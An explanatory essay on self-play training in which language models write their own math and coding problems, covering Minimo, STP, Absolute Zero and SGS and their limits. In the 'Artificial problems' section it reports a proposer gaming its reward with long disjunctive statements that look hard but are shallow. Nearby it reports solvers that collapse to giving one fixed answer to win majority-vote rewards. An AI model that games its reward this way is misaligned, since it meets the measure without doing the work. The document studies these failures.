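In their accounts of their 2025 olympiad results, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't compare the trained models with their base models over many attempts. Such a test would need hundreds of answers from each trained model and its base model to problems newer than their training data, and people or a proof checker to examine the reasoning. Outsiders can't run it without access to the base model.

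## Whether machines can supply their own training problems

Reinforcement learning can improve a model only on problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others. A fixed set of problems eventually runs out of these, and the model then stops improving, even with a perfect verifier, until it gets new ones that it solves only sometimes. AlphaProof and the programming systems relied on people for most of their problems, but several research groups have trained models to write their own.

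### Measuring what a problem can teach

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and its reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is p. Since r² equals r, the average of r² is also p, so the variance of the reward is

Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls this quantity the learnability of a problem. *LearnAlign* (2025) explains it as the product of two things a learner needs, with p measuring how often it finds a correct answer to learn from and 1 − p measuring how much room it has to improve.

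GRPO learns nothing from a group of G answers that all earn the same reward, and the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance of a group with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

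A success rate p near one half doesn't guarantee that a problem is useful. A model might get long multiplications right half the time, but practising them would hardly help it with geometry. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* also acknowledges that the proof that a model improves most where p(1 − p) is highest needs strong assumptions.

### Human statements of graded difficulty

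In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argued that a set of statements ranging from easy to hard, even without written proofs, could do for a theorem prover what an equal opponent does in self-play. In a procedure called expert iteration, their prover attempted every statement, trained on the proofs that Lean accepted, and tried again.

The first test used 5,600 inequalities that a program had made by combining well-known ones to various depths. The prover eventually solved six of the 800 at the greatest depth. A version that kept searching without training between rounds solved none of them.

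For contest mathematics, people had to write the statements. Polu and colleagues translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand, most of them from textbooks for contest preparation. Training on these exercises, along with the inequalities and Mathlib's theorems, raised the prover's success rate on the miniF2F test problems from 25.9% to 29.6% with one attempt each, compared with 27.2% after training on Mathlib's theorems alone. The prover solved only 100 of the 327 exercises, which suggests that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

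The prover had already learned from human proofs in Mathlib and from proofs of 100 easy inequalities. The experiment therefore shows that a prover can learn from new practice problems without human proofs of them, but not that it can learn without any human proofs.

### Minimo and the Self-play Theorem Prover

A machine can also write the problem statements. In the systems described below, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them, and the same model often does both.

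*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts from the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory and a network with random parameters. Minimo writes statements in Peano, a small formal language whose rules determine which symbols may come next, so even an untrained network produces well-formed statements. A solver then searches for proofs in Peano, which permits only valid steps.

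Minimo ranks its proved statements by the probability the solver assigned to each proof. It labels the least probable tenth "hard", the most probable half "trivial" and the rest "easy". The proposer trains on these labelled statements, without a numerical reward, and then has to write hard ones. As the solver improves, the old hard statements become easier for it, so the proposer must write harder ones.

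At first, the solver proves only 10–20% of the statements, but a failed search often proves something else. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo relabels that search as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3 and trains on it. Without relabelling, the proposer ended up writing only easy statements in all three fields.

Over five rounds of training, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also became better at proving 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. These theorems are beginners' exercises, and Minimo had trained on none of them. Poesia and colleagues used human theorems only as a test, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on them would have worked better.

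Minimo's statements became harder mostly by becoming longer. In the last round, the group theory statement with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, and multiplying by it changes nothing, so the statement is true but pointless. Minimo can't get to deeper results because it starts every proof from the axioms instead of building on earlier theorems, as mathematicians do.

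The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP; Dong and Ma, 2025) starts from a language model and uses Lean or Isabelle, another proof assistant, as its verifier. Its proposer trains on earlier conjectures that the solver proved in only a few of its attempts. The system also filters out inelegant conjectures. During training in Lean, it generated 51.3 billion tokens and proved 28.5% of the formal statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best result, from expert iteration without invented conjectures, was 13.1%. Because that figure is from earlier work, differences in models or computing may explain part of the gap. STP also solved 8 of the 644 PutnamBench problems, one more than Goedel-Prover.

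### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. One pretrained language model writes short programs with inputs, and Python runs them to find the outputs. The model then practises three kinds of task: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a known output, and writing a program that fits several examples. Python also checks the model's answers.

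The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate, except that a task the solver always or never solves earns 0. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, although with eight attempts a task solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns only 0.5. Very hard tasks usually earn nothing, because all eight attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest at p ≈ 0.26. A reward of p(1 − p) would be highest at p = 0.5, so the proposer's reward favours somewhat harder tasks.

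Among models with 7 billion parameters, the best one trained on its own tasks averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best rival trained on problems that people had collected. But these two models had different starting points. Comparing models with the same starting point gives a mixed result:

| Starting model | Before training | Best rival trained on human-collected problems | Trained on its own tasks |
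|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Most rival models had trained on only one of the two subjects, which lowers their combined average. In mathematics alone, the best 7-billion-parameter rival scored 45.8, and the best Absolute Zero model of that size scored 39.1. At this scale, training on self-made tasks can therefore give results comparable to training on thousands of human-collected problems, but not clearly better ones.

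The Qwen coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics after training only on programs. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as reasoning skill carrying over between subjects. But a related Qwen2.5 model improved at mathematics even with random rewards, so training may partly have drawn out what the coder model already knew. Llama gained only 3.4 points in mathematics.

### The argument for doing without human problems

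These systems suggest an argument that people need not supply any more training problems:

1. A solver keeps improving as long as it receives problems that it sometimes solves.
2. A proposer that trains alongside the solver can keep writing such problems.
3. A program can check that the problems are sound and the answers correct.
4. What the solver learns from them also helps with problems that people care about.

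If all four premises hold, people would need to supply only a starting model and a verifier, and the system could improve for as long as it had computing power. Zhao and colleagues add that a system that has surpassed people may have little left to learn from human problems. The premises are plausible over short training runs, but longer runs and controlled experiments have exposed weaknesses in each.

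### Faulty problems

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much training depends on checking the problems. In a setup similar to Absolute Zero's, a model had to predict the output of programs it had written. Normally, a filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards they tried.

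Some programs have no single correct output. For example, a program may print the members of a set in an order that changes from run to run. Even a solver rewarded for matching Python's actual output learned nothing useful from such programs.

Other solvers earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. They still reached 67% with the filter, but without it they learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Agent0, which also trains its solver on majority answers. Majority voting allows self-play without a verifier, but it can reinforce a mistake that most of the answers share.

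Running a program can't reveal every faulty problem. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer describes an optimisation problem in words and writes a formal version with code to solve it. The solver sees only the description. If the formal version doesn't match it, training may penalise a correct answer to the problem as described. As with AlphaProof, a person or another system has to check that the translation is accurate.

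### Artificial problems

Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tests whether self-made problems help with a fixed goal. The goal was to prove 3,323 theorems, which another model had translated into Lean from human problems. For every unsolved theorem, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. Its reward is the product of two scores:

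R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the new theorem, except that it is 0 when the solver never succeeds or the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. R_guide comes from the Guide, a language model that scores the new theorem on its relevance and how clearly it is stated.

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system one way or another and fitted curves to estimate the share of theorems each version would eventually solve. Without the Guide, the estimate fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. The proposer also began writing long statements of the form "A or B or C", which made up over 80% of its output but less than 10% of the original theorems. Proving such a statement requires proving only one of its parts, so a proposer can make it look complicated without making it deep. The solver could prove more of the proposer's statements, but they helped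 it less with the original theorems.

The difference of 1.6 points is small, given that refitting the curve to half the data could shift the estimate by 1.1 points. The unsolved theorems mattered more. Without these theorems or the Guide's scores, the proposer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The full system's estimate was about 7% higher. This is strong evidence against the premise that practice on any suitably difficult problems helps with the problems people care about.

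The 7-billion-parameter solver eventually solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. But it made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, while the larger model made four attempts without such training. The comparison shows that long practice on a fixed set of theorems helps, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is generally the better prover.

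### Loss of variety and stalled progress

A proposer can also keep writing versions of the same problem. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when its starting statements are diverse. Changes in wording can hide the repetition, an effect that *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) calls the "diversity illusion". Absolute Zero prompts its proposer with some earlier tasks and an instruction to write different ones. Other systems use outside material. *Learning What to Practice* mentions SPICE, which bases its questions on documents, and R-Few, which uses labelled examples.

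Keeping the proposer fixed prevents it from getting worse, but Bailey and colleagues found that the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the proposer wrote. This version did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than both the full system and the version without the Guide. The solver can also stall training. With one common training method, its answers became so uniform that it solved each theorem either every time or never, so the proposer received almost no reward and stopped learning. Pu and colleagues found that a strict filter kept training stable, but progress still leveled off because the proposer ran out of new kinds of problems.

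Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse when progress could continue. They treat theorems as a network in which related ones are linked, and the proposer moves at random from theorems already proved to their neighbours. If the network is well connected and the solver learns as they assume, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. But trivial variations can also increase this number, so they introduce a measure of diversity and a proposer designed to increase it.

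*CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same 3,323 theorems but replaces the Guide's judgment with a calculation. It calculates how training on a known proof would change the solver's parameters, then rewards the proposer for problems that would change them in a similar direction. One version also rewards novelty. The proposer still starts from theorems in the human-derived set.

### Human inputs behind self-made problems

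| System | What training encourages the proposer to write | Verifier | Main human inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Statements with improbable proofs | Peano | Axioms and the formal language |
| STP | Elegant conjectures that the solver rarely proves | Lean or Isabelle | A language model and existing formal statements |
| Absolute Zero | Tasks that the solver sometimes fails | Python | A pretrained model and three kinds of task |
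| SGS | Clear, relevant theorems that the solver sometimes fails to prove | Lean | A pretrained prover, theorems based on human problems, and the Guide's instructions |

People shaped SGS's new problems without writing any of them. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions by repeatedly reading generated theorems, identifying flaws and telling the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. They think a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the theorems that make useful practice will change as the solver improves.

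Minimo used the least human data of the four and proved only beginners' exercises. The other three worked on harder problems but started from models trained on human text or code. None has shown that a machine can reach superhuman mathematics or programming on problems it invented.
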